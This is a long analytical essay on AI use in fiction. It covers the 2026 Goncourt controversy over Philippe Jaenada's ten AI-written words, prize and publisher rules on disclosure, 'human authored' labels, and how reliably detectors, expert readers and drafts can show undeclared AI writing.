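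Opponents can also argue that shame about using AI is useful and that the prize will reduce it. Publishers can't reliably detect AI-generated text, so much of what stops novelists from using it is fear of what colleagues and readers would think. If a jury under Jacques Attali gives such a book an award and newspapers interview the winner, some of that fear will fade. More authors may then use models, and some won't disclose it.

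But the same fear keeps authors who already use models silent. Nobody knows whether a respectable, declared kind of AI fiction would lead these authors to disclose their use of models or lead more authors to start using them. One new prize will probably do little of either this year. A Pascal winner that sold 200,000 copies would have a larger effect, because publishers would start looking for the next one.

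Whether it would be bad for AI novels to become normal depends on the other objections. Someone who thinks a declared AI novel harms nobody has no reason to mind. But a novelist who found her books in Books3 would see every successful AI novel as another product made partly from her work, without her permission or any payment.

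## The case for allowing some AI use under rules

Some writers accept certain uses of AI in novels if the author declares them, and want publishers and juries to specify which uses are allowed. Philippe Jaenada has become their best-known example, partly by accident. On 4 November, the day after he won the Goncourt, he told the radio station France Inter that he had used ChatGPT for *L'Inconnue du quai de Javel*, in one instance to "play with the reader", according to Euronews' *Winner of France's top literary prize admits using AI for novel* (2026).

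More generally, he said that nobody can pretend AI doesn't exist, so writers should use it and get to know it without letting it replace them (Knauth, 2026, *Französischer Literaturpreis*, citing the German news agency dpa).

### Ten words in a Goncourt winner

The novel is about the unsolved murder of Louise Cansot, a 29-year-old artists' model from Brittany, in September 1949. (Noovo Info wrongly dated the murder to the late 1950s.) Jaenada narrates his own investigation and breaks up the grim facts with jokes and digressions, so a conversation with a chatbot fits into this book more easily than into most.

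He says he used AI three times, and he listed the occasions in a statement of 6 November, which Blick's *Polémique au Goncourt* (2026) quotes at length. He asked two chatbots which dries faster on a 17-degree night with little wind, a young woman's long dark hair or the Paris pavement. He made fun of their answers, which were ridiculously precise and contradicted each other. He also asked AI whether a corpse's fingers wrinkle in hot water as living ones do. Finally, he hid an AI-written phrase in the text for readers to find, and dozens sent him guesses, all of them wrong.

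He gave the answer that evening on RTL. The phrase is on page 215 and plays on a French idiom, *ça ne mange pas de pain* ("it eats no bread"), which people say when there is nothing to lose by trying something. The sentence applies the idiom to believing, then adds that believing doesn't put any bread on the table either. This second half has ten words in French, matching Jaenada's description of "half a sentence, ten words". RTL's headline was "If you like, I'll invent a cliché for you", which was apparently the chatbot's offer.

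Blick calls the book a *roman-fleuve*, a very long novel. If it has 150,000 words, the hidden phrase makes up less than one word in ten thousand. The count presumably leaves out anything Jaenada quotes from the two chatbots about wet hair, which is fair because readers can see that those words are the chatbots'. But the figures come from Jaenada, and Schwartz (2026) points out in *Philippe Jaenada dévoile les trois usages de ChatGPT dans son Goncourt* that nobody has independently examined how he wrote the manuscript.

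### What the Goncourt jury knew

Jaenada said he had revealed the phrase only to the Goncourt jurors, on 3 November. They chose him that day in the first round, by six votes to three for Sylvain Prudhomme's *De l'autre côté du lac*. Schwartz notes that Jaenada didn't make clear whether he told them before or after they voted.

The timing matters less than it seems, because the novel itself discloses the AI use. On pages 237 to 240, Jaenada describes consulting ChatGPT and Claude during his research and mentions that he has hidden an AI-written sentence somewhere, according to kulturport.hu's *A ChatGPT is besegített az idei Goncourt-díjas regénybe*. The book came out in August. Any juror who had read that far therefore knew about the AI use well before the vote, though not which words were involved. (The disclosure comes 22 pages after the phrase, so readers learn about the game when they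 have already missed it.)

The jurors could hardly have learned this from software. All eight books on the Goncourt's second list had been run through version 4 of the detector Pangram by 6 October, according to RTL's *De l'IA cachée dans les romans du Goncourt ?* (2026), but ten words are far too few for a detector to assess.

Being open about using AI didn't protect him much. Euronews wrote that he "admits" using it, and the German headline called it a confession, although he had published the information three months earlier. By 6 November he felt he had to issue a statement calling it ridiculous to think he had used generative AI to write anything in the book. The wording was odd, since he had used it to write ten words, but he was obviously tired of the subject. A less successful author who saw those headlines might decide to leave out a disclosure like the one on pages 237 to 240.

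### Squaring Jaenada with Orélien

People complained on social media that the Academy had rewarded one author who spoke openly of using AI after removing another on suspicion of it. The Academy's reasons for removing Orélien's novel largely answer that complaint. It believed that a model had written the book "very largely", and it also cited his plagiarism. Using AI for ten words in a very long novel is different, and Schwartz is right not to treat the two practices as equivalent.

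But in the same statement the Academy said it did not in any way endorse texts generated "with the help of AI". Jaenada's half-sentence is a very short text of that kind, and the Academy gave the book its prize 39 days later, so the jurors evidently don't apply that part of the statement literally.

If both authors are telling the truth, Jaenada used AI more than Orélien did. Both say they used it for research, but only Jaenada says his novel contains words from a model. The Academy presented its different treatment of them as a judgement about AI, but it depends on believing Jaenada and not Orélien. The Academy has some grounds for this, since Jaenada volunteered the information in print before anyone asked, while Orélien mentioned his research only after Boréal had announced its findings.

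The Academy's rules could require every longlisted author to submit a statement on AI use before the first vote. Schwartz says the Academy is preparing to clarify its rules, and Claudel wants them to exclude AI. A strict exclusion would have barred the novel his jury has just chosen, so he will need either an exception for small, declared uses or a definition of "using AI" that doesn't cover them.

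### Rie Qudan's chatbot

A Japanese jury had dealt with a similar case nearly three years earlier. In January 2024 Rie Qudan won the Akutagawa Prize, Japan's best-known award for new literary writers, for a novel later published in English as *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. After the announcement she told reporters that about 5% of the book consisted of sentences taken word for word from ChatGPT.

The novel is set in a near-future Tokyo, where an architect is designing a comfortable high-rise prison for criminals whom society now sees as deserving sympathy. The characters consult a chatbot, and Qudan later explained that the generated sentences were its replies. She writes with suspicion about smooth, considerate language that avoids anything unpleasant. Chatbots produce plenty of it, so she had a good artistic reason to use a real one.

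The jurors had made their choice before she spoke, but she kept the prize. One of them, the novelist Keiichiro Hirano, wrote that the jury saw no problem, since anyone who read the book could see that generative AI was part of the story. He added that other uses might well cause trouble in future. His defence is good but incomplete, because readers who knew that a fictional machine was speaking couldn't know that a real one had written the lines.

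At 5%, a 50,000-word novel would contain 2,500 generated words, 250 times as many as Jaenada's. Yet many readers will find Qudan's use easier to accept, because her generated text appears where they expect to hear a machine, whereas Jaenada's half-sentence passes for the narrator's own wit until he reveals the trick. A rule that only counts words would wrongly treat Qudan's use as the less acceptable of the two.

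Qudan has since used AI much more extensively, again openly. In 2025 the Japanese magazine *Kohkoku* published a short story of hers for which ChatGPT supplied about 95% of the text, a proportion that was the point of the commission.

### What the rules say

French publishing had no collective rules on AI when the Orélien affair began, according to Yaktu. Publishers were discussing codes of good practice, contract clauses committing authors to certain working methods, and a requirement to keep drafts and their metadata. Publishers and prize organisers elsewhere have gone further, but their approaches differ.

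In December 2025 the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association, an American body whose members vote for the Nebula Awards, adopted a rule that allowed some AI use. It barred works written entirely by a model but let other authors who had used one compete if they disclosed it, so that voters could decide for themselves. Members protested so strongly that within days the board apologised and replaced the rule with a ban.

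The Authors Guild, the main American writers' organisation, has drafted a clause for authors to propose to their publishers. It requires authors to disclose any AI-generated text in the manuscript and caps it at a suggested 5%. Amazon's self-publishing terms are also a contract, and probably affect more books than any other.

| Rule | What it bans | What the author must declare | Who checks | Penalty |
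| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prix Goncourt | Nothing explicit yet; the Academy removed a novel it judged "very largely" the product of AI | Nothing so far | The jurors, who relied on outside analyses in Orélien's case | Removal from the list |
| Nebula Awards, since December 2025 | Works that a model wrote wholly or partly | Any use of a model while creating the work | The association, relying on what nominees tell it | Disqualification |
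| Commonwealth Short Story Prize | AI-written stories, to judge by the inquiry into Jamir Nazir | That the story is the entrant's own work | The Commonwealth Foundation, after readers complained | Not tested on Nazir, whom the foundation cleared |
| Authors Guild model clause | More than an agreed share of generated text, with 5% suggested | Any generated text in the manuscript | The publisher | The usual ones for breach of contract, such as rejecting the book |
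| Amazon self-publishing | Nothing merely because AI produced it | AI-generated text, images and translations, but not AI-assisted work | Amazon | Amazon can take the book off sale |

All of these rules except the Goncourt's call for a declaration from the author. A Nebula nominee who admits to using a model is disqualified, so the declaration excludes only those who answer honestly. An author with the Guild's clause, however, can declare a page of generated text and still publish the book. People are more likely to tell the truth when the penalty is smaller, which is probably the best argument for allowing some use.

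Allowing small uses protects honest people who use AI a little, but it does nothing about those who use it heavily and hide it. An author whose book is 40% generated has as much reason to lie under the Guild's clause as under a ban.

Supporters of a total ban answer that any allowance will grow. If 5% is acceptable this year, someone will ask for 10% next year, and meanwhile juries will have to argue about percentages. The arguing is a fair concern, but a total ban needs interpretation too, because AI is now built into search engines and word processors. An author who reads an AI summary in search results has used a model for research, perhaps without meaning to. The Straits Times likewise asks whether authors will be allowed to use ChatGPT or Claude for research or writing advice.

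A rule's wording can also leave unclear how much AI help is allowed. The Women's Prize requires "a single human author", which clearly excludes a book that a model generated from one prompt, but it is much less clear whether it excludes a novel by a woman who wrote it herself and had a model improve the dialogue.

Organisers should also announce a rule before authors and publishers have to follow it. The two New Zealand novelists lost their places because of AI images on their covers, but their publisher said the covers already existed when the organisers published the new rule in August 2025.

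### One novel under three sets of rules

Suppose a novelist has written a 50,000-word book in thirty chapters of equal length, and three of them are flat. She has a model rewrite those three, which make up 5,000 words, or 10% of the book, and then spends a month revising the result by hand. How much of that 10% is AI-generated text?

Under the Guild's clause, she must tell her publisher that the manuscript contains generated text, and she may keep up to 2,500 words of it. If 2,000 of the model's words remain after she revises, they make up 4% of the manuscript and are within the limit, but 3,000 words would be 6% and would breach the clause.

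It is hard to decide which of the model's words remain after her revisions. The model will have kept some of her original sentences, which are still hers, and she will have altered many of its new ones, perhaps by a single word. If only untouched sentences count as the model's, she could change one word in each and declare 0%, although the chapters would plainly still be the model's work. Counting every sentence the model touched would require her to declare 10%, however hard she worked afterwards.

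A sensible publisher would ask the novelist for three versions of each chapter: her original, the model's rewrite and the final text. Software can compare them in seconds and show which words came from her and which from the model. The publisher would still have to decide how much she must change a sentence before it counts as hers, and the clause should state that threshold. The comparison is impossible if she has saved new text over old, so before she starts, the publisher would have to ask her to keep every version.

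The Nebula rule is quick to apply. She used a model while creating the book, so she is disqualified, and she would be even if she had thrown away all the rewrites and gone back to her own chapters. Jaenada would be disqualified too, for ten words. A volunteer who runs an award with hundreds of eligible books may reasonably prefer a rule that doesn't require measuring AI use, but this one treats this writer exactly like someone who generated the whole novel.

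Amazon probably wouldn't ask her to disclose anything, because she wrote the chapters first, and its terms treat text as AI-assisted when the author wrote it and a tool refined it. If she had instead given the model an outline of each chapter, the text would count as AI-generated even after substantial editing, though the pages could be much the same.

The Guild's clause comes closest to what most people seem to care about, how much of the prose a person wrote. But the month of revision also has some value, and a percentage can't measure it well. She might do better to explain what the model did to the three chapters in a short note at the back of the book, and let readers judge.

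### Labels for human writing

Some organisations instead label the books that people wrote. The Society of Authors launched its "Human Authored" logo in March 2026, which lets authors declare that a machine did not write their work, as Dancey-Downs explains. The Authors Guild had introduced an American mark of the same name in January 2025. The London publisher Faber printed a "Human Written" stamp on Sarah Hall's novel *Helm* later that year.

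These labels involve less checking than a buyer might think. In the American scheme, an author registers the book, signs an agreement and may then use the logo, which the Guild protects as a trademark. The author must have written the text, but may use a spelling checker or look things up with a chatbot. The Guild can confirm who signed the agreement and act against anyone who misuses the logo, but it has to trust the author's word that a model didn't write any of the text.

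Orélien maintains that no sentence in his novel came from a machine, so he could have signed such a declaration in August, but readers would still have had only his word for it.

A signature is still worth having, because signing a false statement is harder than keeping quiet about AI, as most of the AI users in BookBub's survey did. Some authors who would happily keep quiet will refuse to sign a false statement. They won't apply for the logo, so it will mean a little more on the books that carry it.

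In September, in the first days of the Orélien affair, the Paris publisher Éditions de l'Observatoire announced its own label, which promises books that are "100 % human", without AI. A publisher can check this more easily than a writers' society, since it can ask for drafts, discuss them with the author and put the promise in the contract. But it also sells the books, so if doubts arose about one of its best-sellers, it would be investigating a claim it had used to advertise the book.

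"100 %" is also a lot to promise. Taken literally, it excludes Jaenada's novel, which ordinary readers would certainly call human-written. It might also exclude a book whose author asked a chatbot about 1949 train timetables, or whose copy editor used a grammar tool with AI in it. The publisher will have to say whether the label covers research, editing, translation and the cover. The American approach, which allows small uses and names them, sounds less impressive but is easier to follow honestly.

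Labels may also harm authors whose books don't carry them. Most books have no label now, so a missing one means nothing. If most novels had one, readers would begin to suspect the rest, including books by authors who had never heard of the scheme or disliked signing declarations. The many novelists who use AI only to look things up can display a label only if its definition allows research.

### The Society of Authors' charter

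The Society of Authors also tried to regulate the businesses around authors. In mid-October it helped several international writers' organisations launch a charter setting out "commitments to the responsible and ethical use of generative AI services". The charter would have been relevant to, for example, an agent who uses a model to summarise manuscripts or a publisher who uses one to write back-cover texts.

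Barely a week later, the Society withdrew after its members objected. Dancey-Downs finds it confusing that the organisation behind the "Human Authored" logo had backed the charter. The two are compatible in principle, since the logo is about who wrote a book and the charter is about how companies behave, but they give very different impressions. A writer who has just put the logo on her novel may be unhappy to hear that her society is helping publishers to use AI responsibly.

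Rules for responsible use make sense only if responsible use is possible, and authors who object to how companies trained the models deny that it is. They consider even a declared 5% of AI use unacceptable.

The science fiction writers' association abandoned its disclosure rule within days, and the Society its charter in about a week. Both depend on members who feel threatened by AI, so neither is well placed to defend a compromise. Commercial publishers have more freedom. According to Jonniaux, Robert Laffont announced in November, without waiting for a charter, that it would publish the novel that began as a machine-generated draft. Workable rules that allow some AI use are therefore more likely to come from publishers' contracts than from writers' organisations. But contracts are private, so an author could declare everything to her publisher while her readers learned nothing. To prevent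 that, the publisher would have to print the declaration in the book, where Jaenada put his.

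## Whether undeclared AI writing can be proved

A contract clause that limits AI-generated text is useful only if the publisher can tell when an author has broken it. Most of the accusations of 2026 began with a detector's score or with readers who thought the prose sounded like a chatbot's. The best detectors are more accurate than many of their critics assume, at least in English. But they estimate how closely a text resembles a model's writing, which does not establish how the author produced it.

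### How a detector learns

Some detectors measure how predictable each word is, because models tend to pick likely words. These detectors can mistake famous texts for AI writing when the texts appear many times in models' training data. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) gives the Declaration of Independence as an example.

The detection program Pangram learns from examples. Its developers began with about 28 million documents that people had written in 2021 or earlier. For some of these, they had a model write a "mirror", a text of similar content and length. A person's review of a toaster, for example, would be paired with an AI-written one, so that Pangram could not succeed just by learning which subjects AI writes about. Pangram learns to give the mirrors higher scores than the human texts.

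Most pairs were too easy for the program to learn much from. Emi and Spero therefore ran the partly trained program on many more human texts and collected the false positives, meaning those it wrongly labelled as AI. They added these texts and new mirrors of them to the training material, then trained the program further.

The finished program gives a score but no reasons, so an accused author can't rebut it point by point, as they could with a critic who objected to a particular page.

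### What "78% AI" means

A novel is too long for Pangram to score in one go. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that accepted up to 75,000 characters at a time, a quarter of a Prix Pascal manuscript. The program splits the text into overlapping windows of several hundred words and scores each one. Where neighbouring windows get different results, it rescores the area with smaller windows to find the boundary. It then joins similar stretches and labels each as human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted or AI-generated. It can't reliably tell human from AI text in pieces shorter than about 75 words.

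If a detector rates a 50,000-word novel "78% AI", the passages it labelled as AI normally add up to about 39,000 words. The score does not mean there is a 78% chance that a model wrote the book.

Pangram's "AI-generated" label also covers text that a person wrote and a model then substantially rewrote, so the score does not mean that a model wrote 39,000 of the words either. An author who drafted every chapter and had a model rewrite the prose could get the same score as one who typed a single prompt.

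The other 22% wasn't necessarily written by a human. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the detector's previous version sometimes labelled the later parts of long AI-generated documents as human, and reports that the new version does this less often.

The score for a single passage is just as easy to misread. In one of Pangram's examples, ChatGPT cleans up a paragraph about Kazuo Ishiguro's narrators for submission to a literary journal, and the result scores 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score estimates how heavily AI was involved, not what share of the words came from ChatGPT.

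*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (Las Vergnas, 2026) reports small trials of the detector Pangram in which identical sentences changed category when the surrounding text changed. Las Vergnas also submitted a published article containing passages openly credited to ChatGPT. Pangram rated the document 93% human and placed some of ChatGPT's passages in segments it labelled human with high confidence. The article was a PDF with references, and Pangram's developers warn that both PDFs and references can cause errors. A handful of trials also can't give an error rate, but these results are a good reason not to quote one flagged sentence as proof that a novelist used AI.

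### How often detectors are wrong

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) is the most relevant independent test of AI detectors. The two University of Chicago economists collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020, including 1,000 excerpts from English novels averaging 967 words. They had four models, among them GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, write a counterpart to each, then ran all the texts through three commercial detectors and one free one.

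Every detector needs a threshold, the score above which a text counts as AI. A lower threshold catches more AI texts but also flags more human texts. Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that worked best for each detector in each genre. On the novel excerpts, Pangram made no mistakes of either kind. OriginalityAI wrongly flagged 0.25% of the human excerpts and GPTZero 0.45%. The free detector wrongly flagged 53%, so the reliability of an accusation depends heavily on the detector used.

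These results are impressive but probably overstate the detectors' accuracy. Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds on the same texts they used for the test. The human excerpts came from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, so the detectors had to tell older prose from that of a 2025 chatbot, which would be easier than judging a contemporary novel. Some of the human excerpts also lacked full stops, which would make them easy to distinguish from a model's tidy paragraphs.

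Pangram's developers report similarly low error rates. Masrour and colleagues report false positive rates of 0.01% on long English creative writing and 0.49% on poetry. For the next version, *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate of 0.0041%, or one human text in about 24,000. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, that figure comes from a million samples of English web text. It is therefore weak evidence of the error rate on novels.

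The company behind Pangram 4 has an obvious interest in good figures. It works with PubShield, a service that scans manuscripts for AI use, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. But outside researchers have confirmed that Pangram 4 rarely mistakes human writing for AI writing. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran it on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, when hardly any online text was AI-generated, and it flagged only two.

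Pangram 4 was much worse at catching AI text in languages other than English. Visokay and colleagues found that it caught only 70.8% of the AI-written texts in a non-English collection. A low AI score for a non-English text is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote it.

### The missing test on French novels

That collection includes German, Italian, Russian and Chinese, but not French. Emi and Spero tested Pangram on French in 2024 and reported that it correctly classified 98.8% of Amazon reviews, 99.3% of Wikipedia texts and 98.5% of BBC news articles. GPTZero's maker, according to Napier, claims a false positive rate under 1% in every language it supports, including French, but neither this figure nor Pangram's figures are for fiction.

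Nobody seems to have measured how often AI detectors are wrong about contemporary French novels, although detector results have influenced what happened to one. The detector Pangram may well work on these novels, since it does well on English fiction and on ordinary French, such as Wikipedia articles. But those articles have little in common with a first-person novel that relies on repetition and the rhythms of speech.

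Translation makes undeclared AI writing harder to prove. Pangram reported slightly more false positives in version 3.3 for human texts run through Google Translate. An author who drafts in Creole or Arabic and uses translation software for some passages might therefore score higher, even if every idea and image is their own.

The missing test would be cheap. Researchers could take 1,000 excerpts of 1,000 words from French novels published between 2010 and 2021, have several models write counterparts, and run both sets through the main detectors. Pangram charges five cents per 100 words, according to The Decoder, so checking the human excerpts with it would cost 500 dollars. The sample should include many Haitian, Antillean and African authors, and exclude any novel used to train the detectors, because detectors tend to do better on texts they were trained on.

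### Readers who recognise AI prose

Some people are also very good at detecting AI writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid readers to judge whether 300 English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words were written by humans or AI. Half came from American publications such as The New York Times, and models wrote the other half from the same headlines.

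Four readers who never used AI, or didn't use it for writing, did little better than chance. They caught 57% of the AI articles and mistook about half of the human ones for AI, yet rated their confidence at four out of five on average. Five readers who often used AI for writing did far better, and their majority verdict was wrong about only one article in 300.

The title of the study makes this ability sound more common than it is. One of the five came from the original group of readers. To find the other four, Russell and colleagues tested ten more people who often used models and had experience editing AI text, and six failed. The successful readers were also less reliable individually than as a group. Their false positive rates ranged from 1.3% to 12%, and one caught only five of thirty articles by a newer OpenAI model, o1-Pro.

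A juror who avoids chatbots on principle may therefore be poor at recognising their prose, even if they know literature well. A publisher could hire a panel of readers who are good at it. Five people reading a 50,000-word novel would need about 17 hours in total, which would cost 250 to 500 dollars at the rates Russell and colleagues paid. Unlike a detector, the panel could explain its verdict, and the author could reply. But someone would first have to find five readers who can recognise AI writing in French and test them on fiction.

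### Why a rare error can still hit innocent authors

If few novels are written with AI, even a small error rate can make a large share of accusations false. A French autumn season has roughly 500 novels. If humans wrote nearly all of them, a detector that catches 95% of AI-written books and wrongly flags 1% of human ones would wrongly flag about five.

If a detector flags 95% of AI novels and 1% of human ones, the share of flagged books that are human-written rises as AI novels become rarer. If 10% of 500 novels are AI-written, the detector flags on average 47.5 of the 50 AI novels and 4.5 of the 450 human ones, so about 9% of the flagged books are human-written. If only 1% are AI-written, it flags on average 4.75 of the five AI novels and 4.95 of the 495 human ones, so about half of the flagged books are human-written.

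The table repeats the calculation with error rates from the studies.

| Who or what judges the text | AI texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged | Flagged novels that are innocent, if 10% are AI-written | The same, if 1% are AI-written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector in the example | 95% | 1% | 9% | 51% |
| GPTZero on English novel excerpts (Jabarian and Imas) | 96.8% | 0.45% | 4% | 32% |
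| OriginalityAI on the same excerpts | 99.4% | 0.25% | 2% | 20% |
| Pangram on the same excerpts | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pangram, if its true error rate is 0.3% | 100% | 0.3% | 3% | 23% |
| Pangram 4 on non-English AI texts and old web pages (Visokay and colleagues) | 70.8% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Most accurate expert on human articles (Russell and colleagues) | 93.3% | 1.3% | 11% | 58% |
| Least accurate expert on human articles | 88% | 12% | 55% | 93% |
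| Readers who don't use AI for writing | 56.7% | 51.7% | 89% | 99% |

For GPTZero and OriginalityAI, the share of AI texts caught is for the AI model whose texts each detector missed most often. Pangram has a second row because making no errors on 1,000 human excerpts doesn't prove that it never makes them. A detector with a true error rate of 0.3% would have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 1,000 such excerpts.

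Nobody knows which of the last two columns better fits French publishing. The right figure also depends on why someone tested the book. If a publisher runs every manuscript through a detector, humans probably wrote most of them, and the last column is the safer guide. If an editor tests one manuscript because its author has delivered three novels in a year, the chance that AI wrote it is already higher before the test.

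The rates in the table are also for short texts, and a 50,000-word novel contains fifty passages of 1,000 words. With a false-positive rate of 0.45% per passage and random errors, about a fifth of novels written entirely by humans would have at least one flagged passage. A single flagged passage is therefore very weak evidence that a novelist used AI.

Random errors would almost never lead a detector to flag half the passages in a human novel, but the errors may not be random. Visokay and colleagues found that the false positives of a free version of Pangram clustered on particular websites, probably because of their page templates. A novelist's habits could also make false positives cluster, since a style that triggers one on page 10 is likely to trigger another on page 200. In that case, thirty-nine flagged passages by one author would be closer to one piece of evidence than to thirty-nine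 independent pieces.

### Whether agreement between detectors settles it

Philippe Claudel argued on RTL that the detectors agreed about Thélyson Orélien's novel. Agreement can be very strong evidence if the detectors make different mistakes. Suppose two detectors each have the accuracy in the example, and only 1% of the 500 novels are AI-written. If their errors are unrelated, both will wrongly flag one human-written novel in 10,000, and about 1% of the novels that both flag will be human-written. If they always make the same mistakes, the second detector adds no information, and half of the flagged novels will still be human-written.

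Visokay and colleagues tested this on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. They compared the free version of Pangram with Binoculars, a detector that measures predictability. Both wrongly flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. So these two very different programs made unrelated errors on human text, which supports Claudel's reasoning.

Detectors from the same maker are less independent. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that the free version had missed, but only 4% of those the free version had caught. But it repeated none of the free version's false accusations in the sample of old web pages. Several detectors could still misjudge the same lyrical French novel, because their developers may all have trained them on too little prose of that kind.

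Claudel's argument also depends on what he counted, because if five journalists each ran the novel through Pangram, their results were not independent. Even good detectors often disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, and they disagreed on 118. Of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI, GPTZero labelled 108 human.

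However, the conflicting results that the press reported in September don't clear Orélien, because detectors often disagree about texts that a person and a model wrote together. Visokay and colleagues tested two detectors on 258 co-written English essays and scientific texts, where the model had typically supplied about three quarters of the text. The free version of Pangram flagged 94.2% of them, and Binoculars flagged 34.1%. One would therefore expect a split result from a heavily co-written novel, as well as from a human novel that one detector has misjudged.

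### Triplets and repeated phrases

People also accuse authors of using AI because of their style, as Léa Bory did over the repetition and triplets (groups of three) in Orélien's novel. Wall's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* reports that readers of Mia Ballard's *Shy Girl* complained of an adjective before almost every noun, constant similes, lists of three and overused words.

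Models do have such habits. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) describes a program that recognised 89.2% of AI-generated texts using only 14 features of style. It was much less successful with texts that a model had only edited, misclassifying 31.9% of them as human and 5.5% as fully AI-generated. Style is therefore reasonable evidence that a model drafted a book, but poor evidence that it polished the dialogue.

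People like triplets too. Orators have used them since antiquity, and the French Republic has one as its motto. To judge how strongly triplets suggest that a novel was written by AI, we need to know how common they are in comparable human novels. Suppose 80% of AI-written novels are full of triplets and so are 40% of human ones. If 1% of all novels are AI-written, finding that a novel is full of triplets raises the probability that it is AI-written to only about 2%.

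Finding more signs of AI writing in a text helps less than it seems to. Repetition, triplets and a steady rhythm often occur together because they belong to the same oratorical style, so they are not three fully independent clues.

More specific signs are better evidence. Russell and colleagues found that over 60% of the articles they had GPT-4o write mentioned someone named Emily or Sarah, a rate few human journalists would reach. But such signs go out of date with each new model. One of the expert readers relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overused. When the AI articles came from Claude, which this reader had never used, they wrongly accused nine of the thirty human authors.

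Bory at least became suspicious before she ran a detector. That is the right order, because someone who has already seen a high score will tend to find triplets everywhere. A fairer test would give a critic twenty unlabelled excerpts, two from the accused novel and the rest from pre-2020 novels in the same tradition. If the critic picked out the right two and could explain why, her judgement would deserve some weight.

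### Drafts, conversations and questions

The finished text can't show how someone made it. Las Vergnas imagines one researcher who lets a model build an argument and another who works it out in a long discussion with the model. If both then ask the model to write up the argument, they could end up with the same words. Telling the two researchers apart requires looking at the work that came before the final text.

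Drafts are the most useful evidence a novelist can offer, provided an old email or someone other than the author can confirm their dates. Messy drafts, with a character who changes name, a scene in the wrong place or three attempts at an opening sentence, prove much more than one clean early version.

Some word processors keep a history of changes, which can show whether a chapter grew over weeks or appeared all at once. A sudden block of 10,000 characters looks suspicious, but the author may have first written it by hand or in another program, so the history is most useful for deciding what to ask the author.

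An author's conversations with a chatbot would be the most direct evidence, because they show what the author requested and what the chatbot wrote. They can distinguish an author who asked about wet pavements from one who asked the chatbot to write chapter 12. Las Vergnas published the main conversation behind his own article, which he wrote with ChatGPT's help. Few novelists will want to do that, though they might show a conversation to an editor in confidence. However, authors choose which conversations to hand over, and an editor cannot tell if one is missing.

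The companies that make models could provide another kind of evidence. Anthropic's Claude now adds a watermark to the text it generates, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Las Vergnas explains that one kind of watermark slightly shifts the model's choice of words, leaving a statistical pattern that software can detect. Finding such a pattern would be better evidence than a resemblance in style, because people very rarely produce it by accident. But it would show only that the words passed through the model, not whether the model invented or corrected them. Not every model adds a watermark, so the absence of one wouldn't prove that a writer hadn't used AI.

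An editor can also question the author about the book. Asking why a character leaves in chapter 9, which scenes were cut and where the description of the port came from will often expose someone who barely knows the book. It won't expose an author who planned every scene and had a model write the sentences, because that author knows the book well. Nerves or a poor memory can also make an honest novelist seem not to know their own book. Drafts make the conversation more informative, because the editor can ask why a particular paragraph changed between versions.

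All of this takes time, which prize organisers rarely have. The Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026, days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-written. Visokay and colleagues report that the author denies using AI and that the organisers had reached no conclusion. The organisers would be in a better position if they had asked the finalists for drafts before announcing a winner.

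### What would justify ending a contract

A high score from a good detector across most of a novel is a serious reason to investigate. It makes substantial AI involvement very likely in an English novel. The same is probably true of a French one, but this is a guess until someone tests it. The score doesn't show whether the model drafted the chapters or reworked the author's own, or whether someone other than the author used it. A contract may treat these cases very differently.

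A publisher should therefore not end a contract because of a detection score alone, even if several detectors agree. It should first run the same detectors on the author's books from before 2022 and on similar novels by other people. If those also score high, the result probably reflects the style, and the publisher should drop the matter. If only the new book scores high, the publisher should show the author the full results and ask for drafts and an explanation.

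Ending the contract would be justified if evidence from the writing process then confirmed a use that the contract forbids. Chatbot conversations in which the model drafts chapters that appear in the book would be enough, as would a clear admission or working files that contain a model's output and match long passages of the printed text. A tag in a file of research notes would not be enough, because it could also come from a permitted use.

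The difficult case is an author with a very high score, no drafts and no explanation. If the contract required the author to keep drafts, the publisher can act on that breach without proving who wrote the sentences. If it didn't, the author never agreed to keep drafts, and it is fairer to publish the book or negotiate an end to the contract. The publisher can still turn down the author's next novel, which requires much less certainty than publicly saying that AI wrote this one.

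## Whether fiction written with AI can be good and new

Knowing that a novel was written with AI doesn't settle whether it is worth reading. The Prix Pascal jury already knows that every entrant used a model, so it has to judge quality. Three questions are easy to confuse: whether readers can tell AI fiction from human fiction, whether they like it, and whether it does anything new. A reader may not recognise a story as AI-written and may enjoy it, but other people who typed a similar prompt may have received much the same story.

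Researchers at Villanova University in the United States tested 1,682 readers on six short stories, three written by people and three that a model had produced from them, according to 新京报's *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026). The readers found the AI versions more immersive. Both this article and dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) report that readers could not reliably identify the AI versions. But the model worked from a human story each time, so it didn't have to invent one.

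### Trained writers against three models

In the most informative experiment on quality, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, 2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 established authors, among them Annie Ernaux, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each excerpt, the writer received twenty samples of the author's prose, a description of the style and a detailed summary of what should happen, taken from a real passage by that author. The writers had no deadline and earned 75 dollars for an excerpt of up to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 excerpts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro produced another 150 from the same instructions.

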